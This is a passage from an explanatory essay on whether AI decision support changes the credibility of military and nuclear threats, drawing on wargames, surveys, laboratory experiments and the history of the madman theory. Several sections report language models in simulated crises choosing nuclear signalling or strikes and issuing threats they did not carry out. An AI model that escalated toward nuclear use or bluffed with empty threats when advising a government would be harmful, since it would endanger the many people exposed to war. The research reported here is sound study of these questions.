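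A rival's estimate of r may depend more on headlines than on any of these details. King's College London's announcement of Payne's study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), notes that full-scale nuclear war was rare. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. An official who had read only the Axios article would probably estimate r to be well above what Jensen and colleagues found.

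### Threatening only when it is meant

AI could also make threats more believable without changing what a leader does in any crisis, by helping the government predict which threats it would carry out. Suppose a government faces 100 disputes and would fight in 30 of them, but can't tell beforehand which ones. If it makes a threat in all 100, each is 30% credible. If better analysis identifies 50 of the 70 disputes in which it would back down, the government can stay silent in those and make only 50 threats, 30 of which it would carry out if challenged. A rival that knows this would find each threat 60% credible.

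Whether this helps depends on how likely a fight must be to deter the rivals. If it takes a 40% chance, the original threats deterred nobody and the new ones deter all 50 rivals who receive them. If 25% is enough, the original threats had already deterred all 100, and the government has now given half of them a reason to attack, because they can infer from its silence that it won't fight. The example also assumes that the government doesn't bluff, but a leader who learned from the software that a threat was empty might make it anyway.

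Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a related question in a model of brinkmanship. Two parties keep escalating until one concedes or a disaster that neither controls ends the contest. A party that concedes gets 1, a party that prevails gets 1 plus the prize's value to it, and a disaster leaves both with 0. Each party has only a private estimate of the prize's value to it. It keeps escalating as long as that value, multiplied by the chance that its opponent is about to concede, exceeds the added risk of disaster.

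They prove that when two otherwise equal parties both learn more accurately what the prize is worth to them, the contest becomes more likely to end peacefully. Suppose the prize's value to each party is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If poor analysis leaves both parties with estimates spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the model's formulas give a 73% chance that one concedes before disaster. If both know the exact value, the chance rises to 79%. Parties that discover they care little concede sooner, while those that care a lot hold out longer. The early concessions have the larger effect because the contest ends as soon as either side gives in.

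A government that keeps escalating despite good information about its own interests is therefore more likely to be serious about its threat. But the result holds only if the information makes neither side more optimistic on average. If software raised both governments' estimates of what they stood to gain, disaster would become more likely. A small improvement in only one side's information helps half as much as improving both sides' when the two start out equal, and can make disaster more likely when they start out unequal. The guarantor and its rival would rarely be equal, since the guarantor is defending an ally and the rival wants land on its own border.

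The model also concerns what a government knows about its own stakes. Most military AI gathers information about the enemy, so even if a system tracked every Russian tank, Washington might learn nothing from it about how much Estonia matters to the United States.

### Can a rival predict the advice?

Governments may build decision support on models that their rivals can also use. For example, NATO's version of the Maven platform can run models from Mistral and Meta, and anyone can download some of those companies' models. A rival could describe the crisis to its own copy, ask what the government that made the threat should do, and defy the threat if the answer is to back down.

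Suppose h is 5%, w is 50% and the system recommends a strike in 10% of crises. A rival that knows only these averages sees a 7.5% chance of a strike in every crisis. A rival that can predict the recommendation sees a 52.5% chance when the system will recommend a strike and a 2.5% chance when it won't. If the rival's threshold is 10%, prediction helps the guarantor, because the rival holds back in one crisis in ten instead of never. If the threshold is 5%, prediction hurts the guarantor, because the rival invades in nine crises out of ten instead of never.

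Real predictions would be less reliable. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The rival could ask its copy 1,000 times and estimate r fairly precisely, but the rival still would not know which answer the guarantor's leader had received. This resembles Schelling's roulette wheel, except that the leader can ignore an unwelcome result or ask again.

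The guarantor's system would also have classified intelligence and secret instructions that the rival's copy lacked. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. They found that the added sentences raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. They also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

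Payne's games show how prediction can work for a long time and then fail. The models' forecasts were fairly accurate on average, and Claude's were the most accurate. GPT-5.2's opponents learned that it tended to do less than it threatened, and they took advantage. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and read an unfulfilled nuclear threat from GPT-5.2 as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini pointed to the same record of empty threats and predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one.

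A government that tested its copy of a rival's AI adviser in peacetime could make the same mistake, since deadline pressure might change the advice. The test would also predict only the software's advice. To predict the decision, the government would have to know how the leader and other advisers would react to that advice. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* proposes simulating whole advisory groups, including whose views the leader hears and who makes the final choice, but a foreign government would usually have to guess both.

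Payne had models play against copies of themselves, a situation similar to two governments using the same model, and the results were very different. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Each model played only one such game, so either result could be due to chance. But both pairs rated each other's credibility highly, and Claude's copies escalated faster because each predicted that the other would escalate.

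## How have human players treated rivals that rely on AI?

A few researchers have tested how people respond when they learn that a rival government takes advice from AI. In the most direct test, held at George Mason University in Virginia in December 2023, a team playing China faced two American governments at once, one run by humans and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4. The China team backed down against the humans but attacked when it faced the AI.

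### A bold council and a cautious machine

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game in which an American destroyer breaks down near the Taiwan Strait in 2026 and Chinese ships block attempts to help it. A council of nine former officials and other security specialists advised the president, and GPT-4 played the same nine posts on a separate council. Both councils received the same news over three turns of about 40 minutes each. Staff from the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each council separately. In the game, the president automatically adopted everything a council recommended.

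The human council ordered the navy to reach the destroyer, using lethal force if necessary. When China threatened trade routes, the council prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait. After a laser disabled an American satellite, the council told China that it would treat any attack on US forces, including satellites, as an act of war. GPT-4 generated orders for the fleet to avoid offensive action, a proposal for high-level talks, and sanctions limited to Chinese military commanders.

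In the last turn, China moved troops close to Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast. Facing the human council, the China team pulled these troops back and reopened talks, even though the council had concluded that it couldn't defend the small islands and had authorised force only for the main one. Facing GPT-4, the team seized the islands and kept blockading the strait in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan itself, although GPT-4 had raised military readiness and recommended preparing a rapid response. According to the debriefings, GPT-4 became firmer too late to change the opinion the team had already formed.

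Jaffer and Jones attribute the result to the signals each council sent. The human council seemed more serious and more willing to use force, and the China team might have treated a timid human council in the same way. The game can't settle this, because it covered only two of the four combinations needed:

| | Aggressive signals | Cautious signals |
|---|---|---|
| Human council | China backed down | Not played |
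| GPT-4 council | Not played | China took Kinmen and Matsu |

GPT-4's diplomatic messages also never specified what would happen if China misbehaved. The China team had no threat from GPT-4 to believe or disbelieve, so the game is weak evidence about the credibility of threats backed by AI. It is better evidence that a government will look cautious if it always follows a cautious adviser, and that one firm move at the end may not correct that impression.

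Even this evidence comes from a single game in which Americans played China. The organisers did not fully separate the China team from the human council's discussions, so the team may have heard how determined the humans sounded. GPT-4 is also an old model, and its caution may have come from its safeguards or the wording of its instructions. War on the Rocks reports that in more recent games between models, the models chose peaceful ways out until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

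GPT-4 made its decisions without human involvement, whereas a leader using AI decision support would still make the choice. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human players had considered. In the debriefings, the players told the organisers that they would probably have adopted many such ideas if their staff or an AI assistant had proposed them. These measures would have added to the council's threats without replacing them, so the China team would probably still have seen a government willing to fight.

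### Uncertainty about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games held in early 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years of national security experience. The players led Green State, which had promised to defend its small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers scripted Purple's moves so that every player faced the same behavior. They randomly divided the players into two groups and told one group how much Purple relied on AI, which was about as much as Green did. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how much.

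In the first round, Purple and Orange were in a crisis over disputed waters, and each player chose three responses from a list of 24. Only one of the two groups of players knew Purple's level of AI. The groups did not differ significantly in how they combined diplomacy, information, economic pressure and military moves, or in the average severity of their choices. The group that didn't know Purple's level of AI put more emphasis on diplomatic contact, because its members wanted to find out how Purple's systems might interpret their actions.

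They also tended to probe, choosing level 3 on a six-level scale of severity about 60% of the time. The informed group did so 36% of the time and more often chose the mildest level. The informed players thought that Purple's AI would notice weak signals, so they saw less need for strong ones. If every choice had been independent, a gap this large at level 3 would have occurred by chance only about 3% of the time. But each player made three choices and discussed them with others in the same room, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

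In the second round, Purple struck Orange's bases and killed four of Green's military advisers. The players then chose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Informed players talked about confusing the systems that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the crisis down and give humans time to respond. Uninformed players preferred to hit weapons because they knew too little about Purple's decision-making to target it. These differences in targeting were not statistically significant. Some uninformed players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and make its advice worse.

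In the third round, after large conventional strikes on both Orange and Green, Purple warned that it might use nuclear weapons if Green attacked again. The informed group answered with limited strikes, while the uninformed group chose a significantly stronger conventional response, which its members called "escalating to de-escalate". Uncertainty about Purple's AI apparently made the threat less effective, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

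This result counts against the idea that a government can frighten its rivals by being vague about its use of AI, but it could be a fluke. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 26% of the time. The absence of other differences is also weak evidence that the groups were otherwise alike. With 14 or 15 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a very large effect, one that would put the average member of one group above about 85% of the other. The discussions reduce the effective sample size further, because one persuasive player could have swayed a whole room.

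Neither group faced a rival without AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing how much AI a rival uses, not the effect of the AI itself. Players in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise about artificial general intelligence in China, struggled to verify intelligence and choose a proportionate response too. That exercise also concerned a rival's technical capability more than the advice its leaders received.

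### Autonomy settings and crewed ships

In a RAND Corporation game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed how much freedom their weapons had to act in order to signal resolve and commitment. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance China, the strongest power in East Asia, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons.

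The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020), a Japanese organisation, gives a move-by-move account of the game. The United States and Japan held a large naval exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched. The display may have discouraged China from acting near the islands, or it may have had no effect. Missile defences that fire by themselves protect a ship but don't commit anyone to punishing the attacker, so they restrict a government's choices much less than an automated strike would.

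China then used its AI to plan a blockade, and the AI sent a single destroyer to close a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. Compellence depends on the target understanding what it has to do to end the pressure. A government that follows advice its rival can't make sense of may gain no concessions, even if it is entirely serious.

After this failure, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets. The allies withdrew and China declared victory, but the American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued. In RAND's *The Serious Side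 of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalls that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND concluded that crewed forces may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones. An attacker who sinks a crewed ship has to expect a much angrier response than one who shoots down a drone. In the running example, soldiers stationed in the ally's territory raise the rival's estimate of retaliation because their deaths would put pressure on the guarantor's leader to act. Drones in the same place would create less pressure. But a rival could misjudge how much less. In the game, China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was fairly safe, yet the allies responded by killing a submarine crew. If drones lower the rival's estimate of retaliation more than they lower the actual chance of it, they weaken deterrence and the guarantor could still end up in the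 war.

RAND expected the least escalation when humans make the decisions and machines face the danger, which was roughly how the United States and Japan operated. China instead relied on AI for many decisions and kept people on its ships and submarines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation notes that the allies' arrangement was less escalatory but made them passive and let China decide when to escalate.

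With only one game and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this was due to AI. War on the Rocks describes a better way to test whether the presence of a crew affects how players respond. Researchers run nearly identical wargames at the same time and change only one factor, such as whether an aircraft under attack has a pilot. Even a clear result from such games would not transfer directly to AI advice, because a human can fly a drone by remote control and an AI can advise the captain of a crewed ship.

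### An AI in the role of Russia

In a more recent game, NATO officers faced a rival whose every decision came from a language model. In November 2025 the National Security Institute, which had also run the Taiwan game, invited 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives to manage an Arctic crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the scenario, in which Russia anchors a drilling platform under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the alliance has to respond. ChatGPT played Russia over five turns that covered about 24 hours.

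The AI was persistent but careful. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film footage that made the inspection look like aggression, but it never made a nuclear threat. Some attachés wanted to remain assertive, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument. A few participants said the speed of the AI's replies put them under constant pressure.

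The attachés had trouble working out the AI's aims. It gave short justifications for its moves but did not explain why it had rejected the alternatives, which made it less believable as a state and made it harder for the allies to plan a response. Participants also observed that it seemed to increase the pressure whatever NATO did. An AI that does this weakens its government's assurance that the pressure won't increase if the rival complies, which makes the rival harder to deter.

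Wolfe was testing whether an AI can simulate Russia convincingly, not how people treat a Russia that relies on AI. The attachés knew that software was playing the Kremlin, and no second group played against a Russia played by people. The AI was cautious partly because its instructions penalised it for risking NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. Experts on Russia thought the real government would have been more volatile.

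### Accidents and AI-run attacks

Surveys can reach more people than wargames can, and they can vary one detail at a time. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. In one, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, and the experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when only humans had operated it.

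The experts may have been less forgiving because they blamed the rival for choosing to rely on a dangerous technology, even though a machine's mistake is weak evidence of its owner's intentions. Whatever the reason, a government that uses AI to make its threats more convincing could face a less forgiving rival if something goes wrong. The finding also affects brinkmanship, which relies on a shared risk of disaster. If each accident is more likely to bring retaliation, the same number of accidents creates a greater risk of war.

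In the other experiment, experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed their own side's intelligence than when humans had. A rival that knew this might think retaliation less likely, even if the AI's analysis was better. In the earlier example, the rival put the overall chance of a successful strike at 8.1%. Suppose AI raises the chance that the guarantor recognises the invasion from 90% to 99% but lowers the chance that its leader orders a strike from 10% to 9%. The overall chance then falls slightly, to 8.0%. But Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg studied individual experts, and a president surrounded by advisers might react differently.

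Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) compared a rival that uses AI as an assistant with one that puts AI in charge. According to the VCU Wilder School, he recruited almost 700 emergency-management and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia. They faced a simulated attempt by a foreign government to interfere in an election. In one group's scenario, human hackers carried out the attack. In another's, AI assisted the hackers, and in the last group's, a "strategic" AI program directed the operation.

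Participants who faced hackers with AI assistance mostly followed their training, like those who faced humans alone. Those who faced the AI-directed operation doubted their training, hesitated to act and asked for more intelligence. The VCU Wilder School also describes two related simulations with military and policy professionals, who hesitated when an AI had the authority to make decisions but behaved much as usual when it was only a tactical aid. These results support the distinction between decision support and automated response.

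Hesitation can help either side. A guarantor's automated threat deters a rival if it makes the rival hesitate before invading. But if an AI-directed attack makes the guarantor hesitate before responding, the attacker benefits, and a rival that expects this hesitation will find the guarantor's threats less credible. Whyte's participants were responding to an attack already under way, so his results fit the second case better.

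A minority reacted in the opposite way. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, found that people who believed AI could fully replace their profession lost the caution that the others showed, and that education did less to make them prudent. A government can't be sure which kind of official will advise its rival, so an AI-run threat that makes most officials cautious could still provoke a reckless response from a few.

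Whyte's participants became more hesitant when facing AI, while Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts became more willing to retaliate against it. This may be because the experts knew that an accident had killed American troops and what had caused it, whereas Whyte's participants, who faced election interference, had to guess what the AI could do next. A rival watching a guarantor's AI in peacetime would be similarly uncertain, but a rival whose soldiers the AI had just killed would not.

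### Delegation in the laboratory

Economists have tested with real money whether people treat someone differently when that person lets software decide for them. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had 2,905 people play five standard two-player games. ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of one player, but that player still received the money, so exploiting ChatGPT's choices harmed that player. The other player made two decisions, one to be used if their partner was deciding and one if ChatGPT was.

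People were less trusting and less generous toward ChatGPT. The players' expected payoffs fell by 6% on average, with the largest loss, about 10%, in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The threat to reject a low offer resembles the threat to retaliate for an invasion, because carrying it out hurts whoever made it.

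People offered about 7% less on average when ChatGPT, rather than a person, would decide whether to accept. One possible reason is that they expected software to accept any amount of money, which would make its threat of rejection less credible than a person's. Another possible reason is that they felt less obliged to be fair to a machine. Dvorak and colleagues treat the offers mainly as a measure of concern for equality. A game in which the recipient has to accept any offer would help to separate the two explanations. If people still gave ChatGPT less in that game, a weaker threat could not be the reason.

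In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people applied different norms to machines that decided how to split resources, but they did not object to machines enforcing the norms. A rival might similarly accept that an automated system will punish an invasion but not trust the same system to be fair to a country that has complied.

The effect on generosity disappeared when participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. They treated these unknown partners about as well as they treated people, even though they expected others to delegate often and about 42% of decisions did go to ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues report the same pattern in the 2025 published version of the study. Governments usually face this uncertainty too, since they know that a rival uses AI but not whether it influenced a particular decision. If they react as these participants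 did, knowing that a rival uses AI will change their behavior much less than being told that AI made the choice.

In the experiment, some participants answered seven questions about their preferences, such as whether they valued fairness or efficiency more, and ChatGPT's decisions reflected their answers. The other players knew this but treated the personalised software no better, so a government may not reassure its rival by explaining that its software follows the leader's own priorities. Previous experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the effect either, so rivals may not stop reacting to AI just because they have become used to it.

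Another experiment suggests that delegation can look like a lack of commitment. In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers were less likely to repay a loan when the lender had let another person make the decision, and even less likely when an algorithm had made it. The borrowers explained that the lender had not put in enough effort or been involved enough. Strategists look for similar evidence of resolve, such as a president spending days in the situation room over a threat to an ally. A president who relied mostly on software might appear to care less about the ally, whatever the software recommended.

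The laboratory evidence of worse treatment is mixed. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) contrasts two hypotheses, each supported by earlier experiments: that dealing with machines makes people more selfish, and that it makes cooperation easier by reducing the influence of emotions such as the desire for revenge and the fear of betrayal. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites 2018 experiments in which pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, to about the level seen between people.

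These experiments were very different from war. The players were strangers dividing small sums of money, with no allies to protect, no advisers and no history with each other, and a mistake could not kill anyone. Most of the games also measured trust and generosity, which bear more on whether a rival believes a promise of restraint than on whether it believes a threat. The experiments show that people can react to delegation itself, even when the outcome affects the same person, but not how strongly government leaders would react in a crisis, when the large possible losses give them strong reasons to work out what the other side will actually do.

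### The same threat, with and without AI

The wargames and Whyte's simulations suggest that officials pay more attention to a rival's actions, and to how much authority it has given its AI, than to whether it uses AI. But none of these studies gave two groups the same threat and told only one that the leader would consult AI before carrying it out. In the Taiwan game, the AI and human councils behaved differently. In the CSIS games, both groups faced a rival with AI. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts judged an accident, and Whyte's participants responded to an attack.

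Jaffer and Jones propose a game between two human councils, only one of which would have an AI assistant. This would show how advice changes a government's behavior, but the opposing team would again see two councils acting differently, so the game would not isolate AI's effect on credibility. To measure that effect, researchers would have to keep the threat and all visible moves the same, vary what participants knew about the advice, and ask those facing the threat how likely the government was to carry it out. One group could learn that the AI had recommended a strike, another that it had recommended restraint, and a third only that the leader had consulted it. A fourth group would read about a leader without AI.

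This would take a large sample. Suppose participants' estimates of the chance of a strike typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each, or 1,600 for all four. Detecting a 12-point difference, like the one Schwartz and Horowitz found for automated threats in their first public survey, would take only about 70 people per group. A public survey could easily reach either number, but finding 1,600 experienced officials would be much harder. The 29 players in the CSIS games would be too few to detect even the larger difference.

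The participants' nationality may matter as much as their number. Americans played China at George Mason, and Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg surveyed American experts. American deterrence depends on what officials in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang believe, and they may expect an American president to use AI in very different ways than Americans do. CSIS recommends including more players from outside the United States. Former officials and military academics from rival countries would be easier to recruit than serving officers, though they might be reluctant to reveal which threats they would believe.

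## Would a rival fear an unpredictable machine as it might fear an unpredictable leader?

The *madman theory* is the claim that seeming irrational or unpredictable makes a leader's extreme threats more believable. A rival may expect a sane leader to back down, but be less sure about one who appears not to care about the consequences. An AI system whose behavior nobody can predict might seem to offer the same advantage without the leader having to seem irrational.

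Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that "at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness" (quoted in McManus 2019, *Revisiting the Madman Theory*). Daniel Ellsberg gave the first full version of the argument in a 1959 lecture. He imagined a blackmailer threatening a war that would ruin both sides, and described two kinds of apparent madness that would make the threat more credible. The blackmailer might seem unpredictable, so that the target thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he might seem to calculate well but from abnormal preferences, for example because he doesn't mind a war. A rival that stood to gain 10 from an unopposed invasion and lose 990 in a strike would hold back if it thought the chance of a strike was above 1%, so a leader would not have to seem very mad to deter it.

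Schelling also thought that rationality could be a handicap in some conflicts, and pointed to mental patients and an anarchist fanatic whose threats to harm themselves were believable. Kahn's doomsday machine would likewise have acted regardless of the consequences, because it would have been designed to. According to a commentary carried by Tufts University, neither Ellsberg nor Schelling ever advised an American president to behave like this. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his lecture as a warning about America's adversaries.

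Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name. In 1968 he reportedly told his adviser H.R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", and to hear that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. He expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be begging for peace within two days. According to Burr and Kimball (2015) in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*, Nixon's confidence came partly from a story about the Korean War. He had been vice president to Eisenhower, who believed that a nuclear warning to China had helped to end that war. State Department officials searched the files in 1965 and found only vague signals that China could conceivably have read as a nuclear warning.

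The tactic works only if the rival notices the strange behavior, believes it is genuine, expects it to lead to something extreme, and thinks giving in will end the danger.

### Three leaders who tried it

In 1969 Nixon tried several times to frighten Hanoi and its Soviet backers. The US Navy practised laying mines so that North Vietnam would expect a blockade of its main port, Haiphong. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, then warned Hanoi of "measures of great consequence and force" unless it responded to American demands by November 1. They planned a bombing and mining campaign for early November, but Nixon called it off in October and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead. Burr and Kimball report that the alert ran from October 13 to 30 and involved bombers, aircraft carriers and missile submarines around the world, while the navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships heading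 for Haiphong.

Nixon wanted Moscow to notice the alert but feared that the American public and US allies would disapprove. The alert therefore used forces that could move without the public noticing, rather than those most relevant to an attack on Vietnam (Seitz and Talmadge 2020, *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*). In later interviews, Soviet policymakers said they had seen some American forces change status but had no idea why. Some evidence suggests they took the alert as a warning about their border conflict with China (Seitz and Talmadge 2025, *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*).

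That interpretation may have been correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not determine whether Nixon meant to pressure Hanoi or deter a Soviet strike on China. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that he could hardly measure the operation's success because "the objectives of the test are unknown".

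On October 27 the CIA reported no sign of acute concern in Moscow. The political scientist Andrew Latham, writing in Asia Times, thinks the alert reinforced Soviet caution, but the Soviets did not change their position on Vietnam. The alert also led to several safety lapses, including a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge the alert ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds".

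In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin, or lose their access to the city and risk war. He drank heavily, pounded tables and made nuclear threats over dinner. Britain's foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything". American officials were more doubtful. Richard Nixon, then vice president, visited Moscow in July 1959 and decided that Khrushchev's rages were an act. Khrushchev also moved medium-range missiles to bases near Berlin, but American intelligence largely missed them.

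Britain and the United States drew different conclusions. According to McManus, the British government was worried enough to consider recognising East Germany and negotiating new terms of access. Eisenhower thought that backing down would gravely damage America's reputation, and he was willing to run some risk of war. In terms of the threshold arithmetic, the British thought war more likely than the Americans did and would tolerate less risk of it. Khrushchev abandoned his ultimatum in September 1959.

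Khrushchev tried again with President Kennedy in 1961. Kennedy recalled that when he told Khrushchev a nuclear exchange would kill 70 million people in ten minutes, Khrushchev looked at him "as if to say, 'So what?'" Khrushchev ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built, but by the time it exploded in late October he had already settled for walling off West Berlin, where Western troops remained.

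In 2017 Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", told the United Nations he might "totally destroy" the country, and implied that he would attack if its leader, Kim Jong Un, made one more threat. Meanwhile his secretary of state said there was no imminent threat of war, and his defense secretary said war was not the goal. In 2018 Trump changed course and met Kim in Singapore, at a summit that South Korean diplomats arranged, probably to prevent a war in their region.

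Trump claimed that his aggressive approach had brought Kim to negotiate. North Korea did stop testing nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles after 2017, but Seitz and Talmadge point out that it may not have needed more tests at the time. Kim renounced the moratorium at the end of 2019 and kept his arsenal. Nobody outside Pyongyang knows how seriously Kim took the threats. Seitz and Talmadge think he probably feared that any concession would bring further demands, which he would have to face from a weaker position.

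### What the research finds

Seitz and Talmadge identify three recurring failures in these cases and others. The target misreads the signal, doesn't believe it, or doesn't trust the madman to stop once it complies. They conclude that the tactic rarely, if ever, succeeds. Their evidence may make the tactic look worse than it is, because a leader whose ordinary threats are working has no need to act mad. Nixon was losing a war, and Khrushchev faced an opponent with a much stronger nuclear arsenal.

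McManus thinks the answer depends on what kind of madness the rival perceives. A leader may calculate rationally from extreme preferences, or may sometimes act without weighing the consequences at all. Either trait may be limited to one issue or extend to everything the leader does. McManus illustrates each combination with a historical case:

| | Extreme preferences | Decisions that ignore consequences |
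|---|---|---|
| On one issue or when provoked | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Possibly helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59) |
| On everything | Harmful (Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion) | Harmful (Muammar Qaddafi in the 1980s) |

The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had called Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". He was convinced that Hitler would fight for the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler also assured him that this was his last territorial demand in Europe. The British agreed to the demand because they were sure that refusing meant war and could hope that agreeing would bring peace.

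Saddam Hussein seemed rational too. British intelligence analysts called him "a judicious political calculator" but thought he had an insatiable appetite for power. The Bush administration saw no point in bargaining with a man who would always want more, and removed him. McManus acknowledges that other causes contributed in all four cases, and that the United States could attack Iraq and Libya because it was far stronger than either.

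McManus (2020) tested the theory statistically in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, using a measure of each leader's reputation for madness. A corrected version of the results covers 62,384 observations, each recording whether one leader started a military dispute with another. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness were 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none. The published coefficients imply that leaders with a strong reputation were very roughly five times as likely. If a reputation for madness deterred rivals, both figures should be below one.

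Rivals may have called leaders mad because they were already in conflict with them. The analysis accounts for each leader's recent disputes, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Strongly "mad" leaders are also rare, and Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence the result most.

McManus also looked at 759 disputes that had already begun. Targets responded with military action in about 42% of them. Judging by the coefficients, that figure rose to a little under 60% when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. This result is fragile, because only about 14 of the disputes involved such a leader, and the effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. A slight reputation for madness did help leaders whose countries held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power, but that finding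 fits a small state facing a larger one better than a superpower protecting an ally.

Survey experiments support the theory more, perhaps because they can change a leader's apparent sanity and nothing else. Schwartz, who also ran the British surveys on automated threats with Horowitz, reports five such experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). Perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage against foreign adversaries but hurt them significantly at home. In Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, Schwartz explains that voters value competence and disapprove of a leader who seems crazy. A rival that sees this disapproval may doubt that the leader can carry out the threat or sustain it.

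Schwartz sees this happening in Trump's second term. In 2025 Trump paused many of his tariffs for 90 days after a bad reaction from the public and business, before striking any deals. He then cut tariffs on China from 145% to 30% without winning any specific, substantive concession. Seitz and Talmadge note that some on Wall Street summed up the pattern as "Trump Always Chickens Out". Canada had a different problem. Its officials couldn't tell which concession would satisfy Trump, because he gave several reasons for his tariffs and had already reopened a trade agreement he himself had negotiated. Britain did make concessions, but Seitz and Talmadge attribute them to America's economic strength.

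Military threats differ from tariff threats, and Trump has carried out his military threats against Iran. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) observes that he uses the madman approach openly and regularly, whereas Nixon used it selectively and in secret. By August 2026 Trump had repeatedly announced that peace was near and then resumed fighting. Iran could hardly doubt his willingness to attack, yet according to Perry World House, the attacks had not made Iran negotiate away its nuclear programme by November 2026. A calmer president might have failed too, but the case fits the claim that a rival has little reason to give in to someone who may attack even if it does.

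### Four kinds of unpredictability

All this evidence concerns human leaders, so applying it to machines requires inference. The word "unpredictable" can also mean several things when people describe software.

*Randomness* means that the same situation can lead to different actions by chance. Commercial language models are somewhat random. In the CSIS benchmark, models gave different advice when they were asked the same question repeatedly. McManus thought leaders would rarely make purely random decisions, but an engineer can easily program a machine to make them.

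*Error* means the system acts on a false picture of the world or fails to do what its designers intended. It may strike when no troops have crossed the border, or do nothing when troops have.

*Opacity* means that outsiders can't work out how the system decides. An opaque system may still be perfectly consistent and may never make a mistake.

A system with *fixed but extreme aims* does the same thing every time and accepts consequences that no sane leader would. One example is a tripwire that launches a nuclear strike in response to a border crossing. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2017) makes a similar point about the small American garrison in Cold War Berlin, which could do little to fight off an attack but whose deaths would have forced a wider war. Such a commitment makes the response entirely predictable, even though it may look crazy.

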